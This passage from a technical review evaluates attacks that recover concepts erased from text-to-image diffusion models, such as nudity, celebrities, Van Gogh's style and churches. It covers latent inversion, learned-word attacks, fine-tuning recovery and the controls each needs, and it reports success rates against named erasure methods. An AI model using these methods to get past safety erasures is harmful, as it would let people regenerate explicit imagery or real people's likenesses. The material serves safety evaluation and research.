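But these controls can't show whether the attack recovered the concept or supplied it, because the direction came from a model that still had the concept. The direction could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues accept that the direction may have supplied the content, and they leave open how much the erased model retained. The effect was also weaker in a fresh test with all settings fixed in advance. On a UCE model with cats erased, the direction restored cats in 7 of 48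 pictures, while the random direction restored none.

### A random network that draws Taylor Swift

Latents give an attack the most room to supply the missing information itself. Xiang and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing Stable Diffusion's denoiser with a network of the same design but with random weights. This network had learned nothing about Van Gogh or Taylor Swift, but inversion followed by sampling still rebuilt pictures of both. The table gives the share of 50 target pictures for which a detector found the style or the person.

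| Inversion method | Van Gogh, random denoiser | Taylor Swift, random denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion, empty prompt | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noised start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

The inversion equation helps to explain this. Take the extreme case of a denoiser that always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step then just multiplies the latent by $A_t$, and over the whole run these factors combine to give

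$$z_T = \sqrt{a_T}\;z_0$$

If the denoiser predicts zero at every step, the seed is just a shrunken copy of the picture. Sampling enlarges it again, so the reconstruction is perfect even though the denoiser contributed nothing. A random network's predictions aren't exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues found that its latents also became far too small.

#### The energy score

TINA+ uses this shrinkage as a warning sign. It measures the energy of each latent, meaning its squared length $\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2$, and compares it with the energy of an ordinary noised picture at the same timestep. Squaring the formula that mixes a clean latent with noise gives three terms. The term that multiplies the picture by the noise averages to zero, and the squared length of the noise averages to $d$, the number of values in the latent. The expected energy is therefore

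$$m_t = a_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2 + (1-a_t)\,d$$

and its variance is

$$v_t = 2(1-a_t)^2 d + 4a_t(1-a_t)\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2$$

The score is the number of standard deviations between the actual energy and the expected one:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the clean latent has an energy of 12,000 and $a_T$ is 0.005. With $d = 16{,}384$, the final latent should have an energy of about 16,362, give or take 181. The shrunken copy has an energy of 60, so its score is about −90.

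TINA+ adds a penalty to TINA's loss whenever the score falls below −10:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eng}} = \max(0,\; -r_t - 10)^2$$

In the example, the penalty is about 6,400. It applies only to latents with too little energy, and its tolerance is wide enough to exempt most plausible ones. The search can no longer return a shrunken copy, and with the random denoiser it found no latent that restored the style or the face. Checking the energy after the search would also have flagged the bad seeds, but the tester would still have had a convincing false picture.

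TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion steps, because the score is oversensitive when a latent contains very little noise. Instead, it adds ordinary noise to the picture's latent and starts from there. As the table shows, starting from the noised latent reduced the false successes, and the energy penalty removed the rest.

#### What remains on erased models

The energy penalty hardly changed the results for Van Gogh's style on erased models:

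| Denoiser | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 0% |
| RECE | 74% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 70% | 68% |
| STEREO | 44% | 46% |

TINA had scored higher on a random network that had learned nothing than on the STEREO model, so its 44% was no evidence that STEREO had left the style in place. The 46% from TINA+ is better evidence because TINA+ fails on the random network. Averaged over eight erasure methods for each concept, TINA+ succeeded in 91.7% of cases for nudity, 89.5% for churches and 66.8% for Van Gogh's style.

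Xiang and colleagues conclude that the erased models retain visual knowledge of the concepts, but their control supports only the narrower claim that the reconstruction depends on trained weights. A random network lacks knowledge of everything in a photograph, including walls, sky and shadows as well as churches. A model trained on everything except churches might still rebuild a church from a starting latent made for that purpose. The energy score can't exclude this, because a latent can have the right length and still encode the picture.

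### The shuffled church

In a relevant test, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the shuffled picture on a model with churches erased. They then generated a picture from the resulting seed and put its patches back in order.

| | Original picture | Shuffled picture |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of the seed | 23,050 | 23,890 |
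| Classifier's score for "church" | 0.99 | About 0.0001, after reassembly |

The reconstruction was poor, at 15 decibels, but CLIP's similarity score for "church" fell by only 10%. Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may seem too powerful for their purpose, but argue that the measures gave sensible results because the shuffled picture had a less likely seed and a worse reconstruction.

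The difference in likelihood is large. For random seeds, the average is about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90, so the church's seed is roughly two standard deviations below the average and the shuffled picture's seed is seven above it. Inversion on a trained model therefore can't reproduce every picture equally well. But a shuffled picture is unlike any photograph, so the test separates natural pictures from scrambled ones, not churches from natural things that the model has never seen. It also used only one picture.

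### Which latent results this weakens

The random-network result counts most against studies that inverted pictures with plain DDIM and checked only whether the object came back. Weng and colleagues did this in their white-box test with an empty prompt, which recovered the object more than 90% of the time on each of ESD, UCE and Receler. We'd expect such similar rates from such different edits if the latent supplied the object. Their pictures and detector differed from those in the random-network test, so we can't subtract that network's rates from theirs.

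Xiang and colleagues' original TINA results had the same weakness but have held up better, because most of the style and object rates survived the energy penalty.

Rusanovsky and colleagues' findings are less vulnerable to this error. Their likelihood depends on the same squared length as the energy score. A fully shrunken seed would score around 15,000 instead of 23,250, and the church's seed clearly had not shrunk that far. Their relative distance could still hide the problem, because it would stay near 1 if the seeds for ordinary photographs had shrunk too.

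### The control that would settle it

The direct way to answer the objection is to run the same attack on a model retrained without the concept. *Machine Unlearning* describes work by Alberti and colleagues that treats such a model as the gold standard for removing data from a diffusion model. To use one as a control for an attack on churches, a tester would:

1. Train a model on a large set of captioned pictures.
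2. Train a second model in exactly the same way, after removing every picture of a church.
3. Erase churches from a copy of the first model.
4. Run the attack on all three models with the same example pictures, the same number of steps and the same number of tries.
5. Repeat it for a concept that all three models have learned and nobody has erased, to check that the attack works on each of them.

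The numbers below are invented. They give the number of successes in 100 tries.

| Input | Original model | Erased model | Retrained without churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "church" | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| Learned word for churches | 82 | 60 | 8 |
| Inverted latent of a church | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned word for dogs | 90 | 86 | 88 |

The learned word for churches succeeds 52 percentage points more often on the erased model than on the retrained one, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The learned word for dogs works on both models, so the gap can't be explained by the retrained model responding poorly to learned words in general. Most of the 60 successes on the erased model must come from something it kept.

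The inverted latent's 92 successes are almost worthless as evidence that the model still has knowledge of churches, even though they make it look like the stronger attack. It does nearly as well on a model never trained on churches, and the two-point gap is well within the margin of error. This would mean only that this attack can't be used to test the erasure, not that the erasure had worked.

The main obstacle is the computing time needed for training. Ren and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 150,000 GPU-hours, although Blank Canvas Diffusion took only 11,432. Cleaning the data is also hard. Ren and colleagues found no paintings in a sample of 10,000 filtered pictures, but a sample of that size can't rule out about 2,700 paintings among 9.11 million pictures. Churches would be even harder to filter out because they appear in the background of many street scenes.

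For painting styles, a useful part of the comparison can be done without any new training. Running TINA+ on Blank Canvas Diffusion with Van Gogh's paintings would test whether the attack can rebuild his style from a model that has learned about photographs but almost nothing about art.

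## Judging whether the concept was removed or only avoided

Few testers can afford to retrain Stable Diffusion without images of a given concept, such as churches, so they usually judge an erased model by how it responds to several kinds of attack. One attack supplies a new word for the concept, another supplies half a picture, and a third adds only extra noise. If all of them fail, the model is less likely to have merely stopped responding to the concept's name. Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods this way, using ten objects and three painting styles.

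### Avoidance and removal

The formula for guided sampling shows the difference between avoidance and removal. With guidance scale $\alpha$, the sampler favours an image $x$ roughly in proportion to

$$P(x)\;P(c \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

where $P(x)$ is how likely the image is under an empty prompt and $P(c \mid x)$ is how well it fits the prompt $c$.

Avoidance changes $P(c \mid x)$, so the word "church" no longer steers the sampler towards churches, but the model is as likely as before to draw one from an empty prompt. Removal lowers $P(x)$ for pictures of churches. The word still steers the sampler towards them, but the model ends up drawing something similar that it still can, perhaps a barn.

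ESD trains the model only on prompts that name the concept, so the result could easily be avoidance rather than removal, even though ESD's target distribution makes pictures of the concept less likely.

| Probe | If the model avoids the concept | If the edit removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | Varied pictures without the concept | The same nearby substitute each time |
| Learned word or adversarial prompt | Concept returns | Concept stays away |
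| Picture with a hole in it | Model fills in the concept | Model fills in something else |
| Half-finished picture of the concept | Model finishes it | Picture turns into something else |
| Extra noise during sampling | Concept sometimes returns | Concept rarely returns |
| Unrelated prompts | Little damage | More damage, especially to similar concepts |

An edit can do some of both, so these are two ends of a scale.

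### Probes that keep the original prompt

**Inpainting** means filling in a missing part of a picture. Lu and colleagues cut a 225-pixel square from the centre of a 512-pixel picture of the erased concept and had the model fill the hole. One model, whose knowledge of Van Gogh's style had been erased with task vectors, still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although it had resisted attacks that used learned words.

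The classification results for this probe are almost useless. The hole covers only 19% of the picture, and the classifier was run on the whole picture, including the 81% that the model had been given. It recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with 77.7% for the original model. A classifier can recognise an airliner from its wingtips, whatever fills the hole. Classifying the same pictures with the hole left blank would have shown how much the surroundings contributed.

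Lu and colleagues also measured CLIP similarity inside the inpainted region, which avoids this problem. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. But gradient ascent scored 24.8, above ESD-u's 23.9, even though they describe gradient ascent's inpainting as barely meaningful. These gaps are too small and inconsistent to show which methods removed the concept and which only avoided it.

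In **partial completion**, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps for a prompt such as "a picture of a church", and the erased model runs the remaining steps from the resulting latent. This tests whether the erased model can finish a church that the original model has begun.

The **added noise** probe injects fresh noise after every sampling step and needs no picture or optimised prompt. The noise moves the sampler off its usual path, so it may produce a church that the edit would otherwise steer it away from. Lu and colleagues tried 24 noise settings per prompt and kept the picture with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept.

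### Results by method

The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column shows accuracy on concepts that were not erased. These figures cover only the ten objects, because Lu and colleagues scored styles by CLIP similarity. The original model drew the objects in about 78% of pictures.

| Method | Name | Learned word | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
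|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
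| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

For UCE and both versions of ESD, the results of every probe are consistent with avoidance. Gradient ascent comes closest to removing the concept. In the final version of the paper, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

RECE's edits seem to have blocked the kind of prompt that UnlearnDiffAtk finds while leaving most of the ability to draw the object. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 7.2% of the time against RECE and 3.7% against STEREO, so a tester who ran only that attack would rate the two methods as similar. But a learned word recovered the object from RECE in 58.2% of pictures, and when the original model ran the first five steps, RECE completed the object in 36.5%.

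STEREO does much better, and every text-based probe in the table suggests removal. But when the original model supplies ten steps instead of five, STEREO's completion rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2%, several times the rates for task vectors and gradient ascent. This agrees with the earlier results from TINA+, which recovered churches from most of its target pictures on a STEREO model. STEREO appears to block recovery through text far more thoroughly than recovery through visual input.

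#### How much the completion and noise results show

The completion probe gives the tested model unfinished pictures from a model that still has the concept, so the pictures themselves supply some information about it. However, the gradient-ascent model turned these pictures into the object only 3.2% of the time, so they don't lead to the object regardless of which model finishes them. General damage can't explain this low rate, since the model still drew unrelated objects 52.2% of the time.

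A low completion rate doesn't prove that the concept was removed. The erased model completes the pictures with the concept's name in the prompt, and the name may activate the edit, as it did in Weng and colleagues' latent tests. Completing them with an empty prompt would show whether this also happens here.

The added-noise results are weaker evidence than they look. Ordinary sampling, with a normal amount of noise, already gave rates of 13.8% on ESD-u, 20.6% on ESD-x and 18.3% on UCE. The stronger noise and the choice among 24 pictures raised these rates by 14, 10 and 4 points. Shi and colleagues later ran the noise probe with one picture per prompt on 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a positive probability of appearing, but they assume that the model has kept a trace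 of the concept, which is what the probe is meant to test.

The probe sometimes works when other methods fail. In one example, it recovered a church from the same prompt and seed after both a learned word and UnlearnDiffAtk failed.

#### What replaces the concept

Lu and colleagues also looked at what each model generated in place of the erased concept as they strengthened the edit. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one substitute. With ESD, the images changed abruptly and then varied, much like those from an empty prompt. These results fit the predictions, but a method that maps "church" to a chosen anchor would also produce a consistent substitute, even if it only avoided the concept. Lu and colleagues accept that this test can mislead.

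The final paper adds a probe that trains a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents, then uses the classifier's gradient to push each latent towards the concept during sampling. This brought back traces of concepts in models where the other probes had failed. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so some of those traces could come from the classifier rather than the image generator. The probe needs the kind of control that Xiang and colleagues ran on latent inversion.

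### Short-term and long-term forgetting

Another way to judge an edit is to fine-tune the model lightly and see how easily the concept returns. As *Erased or Dormant?* explains, this should bring back a dormant concept but not one that the edit has destroyed.

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, turn this into a standard test. Their method, MemoRa, works as follows:

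1. Take six pictures of the erased concept and invert them with the erased model, stopping partway to pure noise.
2. Blend pairs of the resulting latents to get more examples, using spherical interpolation, which avoids the blurry pictures that straight averaging tends to give.
3. Have the erased model denoise these latents, which yields 33 training pictures.
4. Train a LoRA, a small add-on to the denoiser, on those pictures for 500 steps. This takes about 15 minutes.

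They measure the result with a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{erased}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{erased}}}$$

Each $s$ is the share of ordinary prompts that produce the concept in one of three models: the erased model after MemoRa, the erased model before MemoRa, and the original model. A score of 100% means full recovery. Polowczyk and colleagues call forgetting short-term if the concept returns quickly and long-term if it is hard to recover.

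The last column of the table gives FID, where lower is better, for the models with nudity erased. The original model's FID is 17.

| Method | Nudity | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck | FID before MemoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60.2% | 80.9% | 72.1% | 49.0% | 18 |
| SPM | 57.8% | 64.9% | 75.0% | 20.8% | 17 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 41.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 48.2% | 17 |
| UCE | 18.9% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 17 |
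| AdvUnlearn | 18.4% | 4.1% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 19 |
| MACE | 17.1% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 18 |
| SalUn | 7.9% | 84.8% | 62.2% | 51.0% | 34 |
| EraseDiff | 7.0% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 17.0% | 233 |
| ScissorHands | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 129 |

For nudity, Polowczyk and colleagues classify the forgetting in ESD, SPM and Forget-Me-Not as short-term, and in MACE, SalUn, AdvUnlearn, EraseDiff and ScissorHands as long-term. The label depends on the concept as well as the method. SalUn's forgetting looks long-term for nudity, but parachutes came back almost completely.

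The MemoRa paper interprets long-term forgetting as a sign that the edit has replaced the original knowledge. AdvUnlearn is a clear counterexample, because it edits the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. MemoRa scores poorly against it because MemoRa trains an add-on for the denoiser. Learned words, which change the encoder's input, still get past AdvUnlearn, and in *BARRIER* (2026) they recovered nudity in 66.3% of cases.

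The score also depends on the training setup. On ESD, training on one pair of pictures instead of three raised the share of prompts that produced nudity from 68.3% to 83.1%, although image quality fell. A low score may mean only that the setup was a poor fit for the edit.

A model that scores high after fine-tuning may have learned the concept from scratch during that training rather than kept it. Polowczyk and colleagues checked this by training on nude pictures of one sex and testing on the other. After training on men only, an ESD model's detections for one label specific to women rose from 39 to 158, the same count as the original model's. The training pictures can't have supplied those details, so this is good evidence that the ESD model had kept them. They ran this check only for nudity, on ESD and UCE.

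### What success and failure can prove

A successful attack shows that the model can still generate the erased concept only if controls rule out the possibility that the attack itself supplied it. A failed attack is harder to interpret because it can fail for several reasons other than the concept having been removed.

An attack may fail because its search is too weak. In Lu and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk failed about 73% of the time against UCE, even though a learned word showed that UCE could still draw the objects. Since the attack fails so often on a model that largely retains the concept, its failure on another model is poor evidence that the concept is gone. Lu and colleagues' run may also have been weaker than usual, since Zhang, Jia and colleagues had more success with the same attack on ESD.

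An attack may also fail because it uses the wrong layers or directions. When Shi and colleagues added concept directions to erased models, one rule for choosing layers recovered nothing from ESD-u, while another recovered five concepts, including bicycles and trucks. Their sparse directions recovered only one of four painting styles, Seurat's, but a simple average difference between activations recovered the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. They conclude that a failed test shows only that the directions, layers and strengths it tried do not recover the concept.

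A model may also resist attacks because the edit broke it. EraseDiff produced no nudity from ordinary prompts, but its FID of 233 shows that it could hardly produce a normal picture of anything. After MemoRa brought its FID down to 59, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 2.1% to 47.2%. Some of that rise may come from the nude pictures in MemoRa's training set, but the original 2.1% was clearly a poor measure of what the model had kept. ScissorHands resisted even after MemoRa, but its FID was still 118, so its near-zero scores could reflect either removal or general damage.

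The best evidence that a concept was removed would be that the model resists attacks through text, latents and fine-tuning while still generating other images well. None of the methods in these two studies meets that standard.

### The cost to other concepts

In Lu and colleagues' tests, methods that better resisted learned words generally did worse on unrelated concepts, but the size of the tradeoff varied. The learned word succeeded less than half as often against ESD-u as against ESD-x, while ESD-u lost only one point on unrelated concepts.

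These figures probably understate the damage. An edit is more likely to harm concepts that resemble its target, but the "unrelated" concepts were the other twelve in the study, such as golf balls for a model with churches erased.

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this harm is unavoidable. They represent a concept as the region containing all the cross-attention activations that occur when the original model draws it. The overlap $\kappa$ is the share of the target concept's region that other concepts also occupy. They estimate it as the share of the target's activations that fall close to those of a neighbouring concept, which gives 0.27 for castles, 0.81 for horses and 0.89 for dogs.

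The argument for a minimum amount of damage is short. Suppose a prompt nearly always gave a horse before the edit and gives one with probability at most $\varepsilon$ afterwards. The probability has dropped by about $1-\varepsilon$. Assume that it can change by at most $L$ for each unit that the activation moves. The edit must then have moved the activation by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. If other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of the region, the edit moves their activations too, and the average disturbance $\gamma$ to them satisfies

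$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

For the same $L$ and $\varepsilon$, the minimum for dogs is 3.3 times the minimum for castles. The last step needs some care because $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, not of its neighbours' regions. Images of donkeys get worse only if prompts for donkeys often land in the shared part.

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods, and none combined strong erasure with good preservation of neighbouring concepts. STEREO almost never drew the erased concept, even from indirect prompts such as a jockey at a racetrack (3.5% of the time), but it scored only 18.0 on preserving neighbours. SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's embeddings during sampling, scored 85.1 on neighbours but drew the erased concept from 24.5% of indirect prompts. Three methods designed to protect other concepts balanced the two goals better, but they still faced a trade-off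 between erasure and preservation.

STEREO's preservation score was 32.0 for the neighbours of castles and 1.8 for those of dogs, as the theory predicts. But the listed neighbours of dogs are "puppy" and "labrador", and those of horses include "foal" and "mare". An edit that erases dogs should also erase puppies, so part of this damage is correct erasure. The results for donkeys, palaces and fortresses are better evidence of real harm. STEREO visibly degraded images of donkeys when it erased horses.

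*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), by contrast, counts erasure as a failure if the model can still draw a variant of the target. Erasure worked on variants close to the target but less well on more distant ones. Models erased with RECE and AdvUnlearn did relatively well but still drew about a quarter of the variants.

Making erasure more resistant to attacks can increase the damage to related concepts. According to *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), methods tuned only for robustness also suppress similar concepts and harmless things that often appear beside the target. A tester should therefore decide beforehand which related concepts count as part of the target and which the model should keep. For example, losing the ability to draw labradors is a success if the target was all dogs, but damage if it was only poodles.

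## Comparing nudity, styles, identities and objects

Published success rates suggest that some kinds of concept are easier to recover than others. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD is 24% for garbage trucks, 60% for churches and 76% for nudity. Where Van Gogh's style ranks depends on the scoring rule, because the rate is 32% when only the classifier's top prediction counts and 76% when any of its top three does.

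Zhang and colleagues also added more tokens for nudity than for the other concepts, and the plain prompts already worked more often for some concepts than for others. The ranking of concepts is still unclear when counting only the prompts that ESD had blocked. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 70% of these for nudity. For Van Gogh's style, it succeeded on 31% when the classifier's top guess had to be Van Gogh, and on 71% when Van Gogh only had to be among its top three.

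The concept inversion results are not all on the same scale, because Pham and colleagues had people rate the styles but counted exposed body parts to measure nudity. It is still common to test different kinds of concepts in different ways. *HyperErase* (2026) counts exposed body parts over the whole I2P prompt set for nudity, but for objects it uses an ImageNet classifier and prompts built from a single sentence template.

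### Differences within one kind

Pham and colleagues' results for single concepts show how much objects differ. The table gives the learned word's score on each erased model as a percentage of the original model's score for the concept's name.

| Concept | Original model's score | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | UCE | Ablating Concepts | Selective Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 97% | 138% | 44% | 66% | 97% |
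| Chain saw | 68.6% | 93% | 0% | 64% | 26% | 3% |
| Church | 79.6% | 110% | 0% | 103% | 91% | 82% |
| English springer | 93.6% | 51% | 0% | 74% | 35% | 9% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 82% | 59% | 100% | 67% | 88% |
| Garbage truck | 83.2% | 69% | 84% | 108% | 95% | 43% |
| Gas pump | 76.6% | 96% | 105% | 95% | 41% | 72% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 30% | 77% | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 82% |
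| Tench | 79.6% | 75% | 76% | 26% | 37% | 20% |
| Brad Pitt | 90.2% | 68% | 59% | 66% | 82% | 74% |
| Angelina Jolie | 91.6% | 66% | 45% | 71% | 87% | 74% |

On Forget-Me-Not, churches stayed at 0.0% while parachutes reached 93.4% before this adjustment. Churches came back fully on ESD and UCE, so they aren't hard to recover in general. The zero may be specific to that one edited model, since UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches almost every time from Zhang and colleagues' own Forget-Me-Not model.

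Cassette players score low even on the original model. ImageNet has separate classes for cassettes and tape players, which may be why the classifier rarely outputs "cassette player". The learned word's score on ESD comes from only 31 pictures out of 500, so the percentages in that row are imprecise.

Whether faces or objects are easier to recover depends on the erasure method. On average, adversarial prompts restored 77% of the original score for objects and 67% for the two actors under ESD, but 58% for objects and 84% for the actors under Ablating Concepts.

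Changing the attack also changes the order. Kolton and colleagues give these rates for ESD, taking all but the last row from the ZIUM paper:

| Attack | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 2% | 14% | 4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 80.2% | 36% | 66% | 48% |
| ZIUM | 97.1% | 86% | 62% | 76% |
| ReLAPSe-S | 100% | 44% | 96% | 98% |

ZIUM recovered Van Gogh's style more often than either object, while ReLAPSe-S recovered both objects about twice as often as the style. Nudity had the highest recovery rate in every row, but also the highest rate without an attack. On AdvUnlearn, ReLAPSe-M recovered churches and parachutes more often than nudity.

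### Benchmarks that use one protocol

The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* covers ten celebrities, ten fictional characters, ten painting styles and three kinds of unsafe content. It leaves out objects because categories such as cars seem too general for anyone to want erased. For each concept, it runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 Ring-A-Bell prompts on both the erased model and the original. Each table cell gives the erased model's rate as a percentage of the original model's, with ordinary prompts first and Ring-A-Bell prompts second.

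| Method | Celebrities | Characters | Styles | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0% / 0% | 5% / 5% | 57% / 61% | 93% / 98% |
| ESD | 14% / 8% | 7% / 9% | 15% / 14% | 53% / 60% |
| Ablating Concepts | 4% / 11% | 48% / 65% | 65% / 68% | 68% / 74% |
| Receler | 1% / 2% | 4% / 2% | 6% / 6% | 42% / 49% |

Unsafe content has the highest rates for every method, mostly because the methods had never removed it. In most cells the attack hardly changes the percentage, so the benchmark mainly shows which kinds of concept are hard to erase and gives little evidence about which ones return after a successful erasure. The detectors also differ in accuracy. The celebrity detector is reportedly 98% accurate, while the vision-language model that checks characters and styles was right about 83% of the time.

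*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on three celebrities, three characters, three styles and nudity. The next table gives its Ring-A-Bell results, again as a percentage of the original model's rate. AdaVD acts during sampling and removes the part of the cross-attention values that points towards the concept. CASE, the paper's own method, records patterns in the cross-attention layers' output while the original model generates the concept, then edits the weights to suppress those patterns.

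| Method | Celebrities | Characters | Styles | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6% | 2% | 11% | 34% |
| UCE | 0% | 3% | 59% | 58% |
| MACE | 0% | 5% | 24% | 13% |
| AdaVD | 92% | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| CASE | 10% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Nudity is the easiest of the four to recover from ESD and the hardest to recover from CASE, so it can't be uniquely difficult to erase. But CASE had an advantage on nudity because it used 50 varied prompts instead of six templates per concept, and its edit wasn't limited by a list of related concepts to preserve.

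### Removing one learned word after another

Another way to compare concepts is to count how many times a tester can erase a learned word and still find a new one. The developers of *SuMa*, an erasure method for narrow concepts such as a single character, did this as follows:

1. Learn a word for the concept with textual inversion.
2. Erase that word with Ablating Concepts.
3. Learn another word on the edited model, and repeat.

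Erasing one learned word also disabled others from the same run, whose cosine similarity to it was 0.6 or more. Words learned after the erasure were less similar to the earlier ones, at 0.3 to 0.4. The developers then used STEREO's fine-tuning to erase several of these words together. Concept inversion still succeeded 85.32% of the time when they erased two words, but 3.21% of the time when they erased three.

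These are averages over several concepts, so they don't show whether some kinds of concept need more words than others. The developers also continued the rounds for ten concepts and judged the pictures by eye. All ten concepts were still recognisable after four rounds.

| Kind | Mostly gone by the fifth round | Still recognisable in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | David Beckham, Elon Musk, Adam Lambert | |
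| Styles | Van Gogh | |
| Objects | Golf ball | English springer, garbage truck |
| Characters and individual animals | Grumpy Cat | Mickey Mouse, R2-D2 |

Faces seem to disappear soonest, but the edited models may have been able to draw them for longer than the test suggests. The original model drew the test's pictures, using words learned on the edited models. In a related experiment, the developers found that learned words for faces worked on the edited model but not on the original. They saw this for no other kind of concept, though the experiment didn't include nudity.

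### Possible explanations

The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* suggests that unsafe content is hard to erase because many words can lead to it. Kim and colleagues found harmless words such as "figure", "goddess" and "posture" alongside nudity, and an edit aimed at one name would miss many prompts that use such words. UCE's results fit this explanation, since its edit to a list of text embeddings removed celebrities almost completely but barely reduced unsafe content.

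Nudity seems less spread out inside the denoiser. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find and suppress the features linked to a concept. By default, it suppresses one feature for an object. For nudity, suppressing one feature left 47 detected body parts, and suppressing two left 9. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) links nudity and Van Gogh's style to fewer features than churches and parachutes, perhaps because a church has separate parts such as spires and walls. Many different words may therefore activate the same few features. If so, edits based on internal activations should remove nudity better than edits based on words. CASE's low rate for nudity is consistent with this.

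A style might be easy to recover because the model can assemble it from other painters' work. Results from a partial version of SuMa that edits only the cross-attention layers fit this idea. Concept inversion recovered Van Gogh's style in 76% of cases, celebrities in 57% to 73%, characters in 38% to 47% and objects in 29% to 37%. However, Van Gogh's was the only style tested. A direct test of the explanation would be to erase similar painters along with him and check whether his style becomes harder to recover.

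UnlearnDiffAtk recovered celebrities from AdvUnlearn in 52% of cases, compared with 18% for objects and 3% for Van Gogh's style. SuMa's developers attribute this gap to the subtlety of facial features, but fine detail could just as well make a face harder to recover, because a small error makes the person unrecognisable. Concept inversion showed no such gap on AdvUnlearn, recovering celebrities in 77% of cases, objects in 76% and the style in 83%.

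A celebrity also has one main name, so an edit aimed at that name should block most ordinary requests. The benchmark supports this, since every method kept celebrities below 9% on ordinary prompts. But blocking the name doesn't always stop an attack. In Moon and colleagues' test, the model produced no celebrities from ordinary prompts with AdaVD, but Ring-A-Bell recovered them almost as often as from the original model.

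Erasing one object can also suppress similar objects. In *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026), UCE erased several dog and cat breeds, and golden retrievers fell from 90.0% to 5.0%. German shepherds fell from 78.3% to 3.3%, although they were not a target. The paper's own method, ScaPre, cut golden retrievers to 7.5% but kept German shepherds at 76.8%, so an edit can suppress one breed with little effect on a similar one.

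Concept inversion recovered English springers and tench, which have many close relatives, less fully than parachutes, which have few. The results by class therefore don't show that an attack gets help from similar objects the model can still generate after an edit, though it could. One reason may be that the classifier accepts only the exact breed or species. This may also be why Han and colleagues' attack recovered dogs from ESD far more often than it recovered English springers.

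### How to make a fair comparison

The evidence supports only a limited conclusion: common erasure methods remove unsafe content less completely than they remove celebrities. It doesn't establish which kind returns most easily after a successful erasure, because the order changes with the edit, the attack and the scoring rule. A fairer test would work like this:

1. Choose concepts of each kind that the original model draws about equally well. Discard prompts that don't work before erasure. *REFORGE* (2026) does something similar by dropping prompts whose reference picture lacks the concept.
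2. Adjust the erasure strength until plain prompts produce every concept at the same low rate, such as 2%. Report the damage to other concepts, since some kinds may need a stronger edit to get there.
3. Give every attack the same number of tokens, example pictures, search steps and tries for each kind.
4. Measure each detector's errors on generated pictures that people have labelled. If it flags a share $f$ of the pictures without the concept and misses a share $m$ of those with it, the corrected rate is

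$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

If the observed rate is 15%, the corrected rate is 14% for a detector with 1% false alarms and 2% misses, but 7% for one with 10% false alarms and 20% misses.

5. Run the same attack on the original model. If the erased model's rate is $s_0$ without the attack and $s_1$ with it, and the original model's rate under attack is $o_1$, compare the kinds by $(s_1 - s_0)/(o_1 - s_0)$, the share of the gap that the attack closes.
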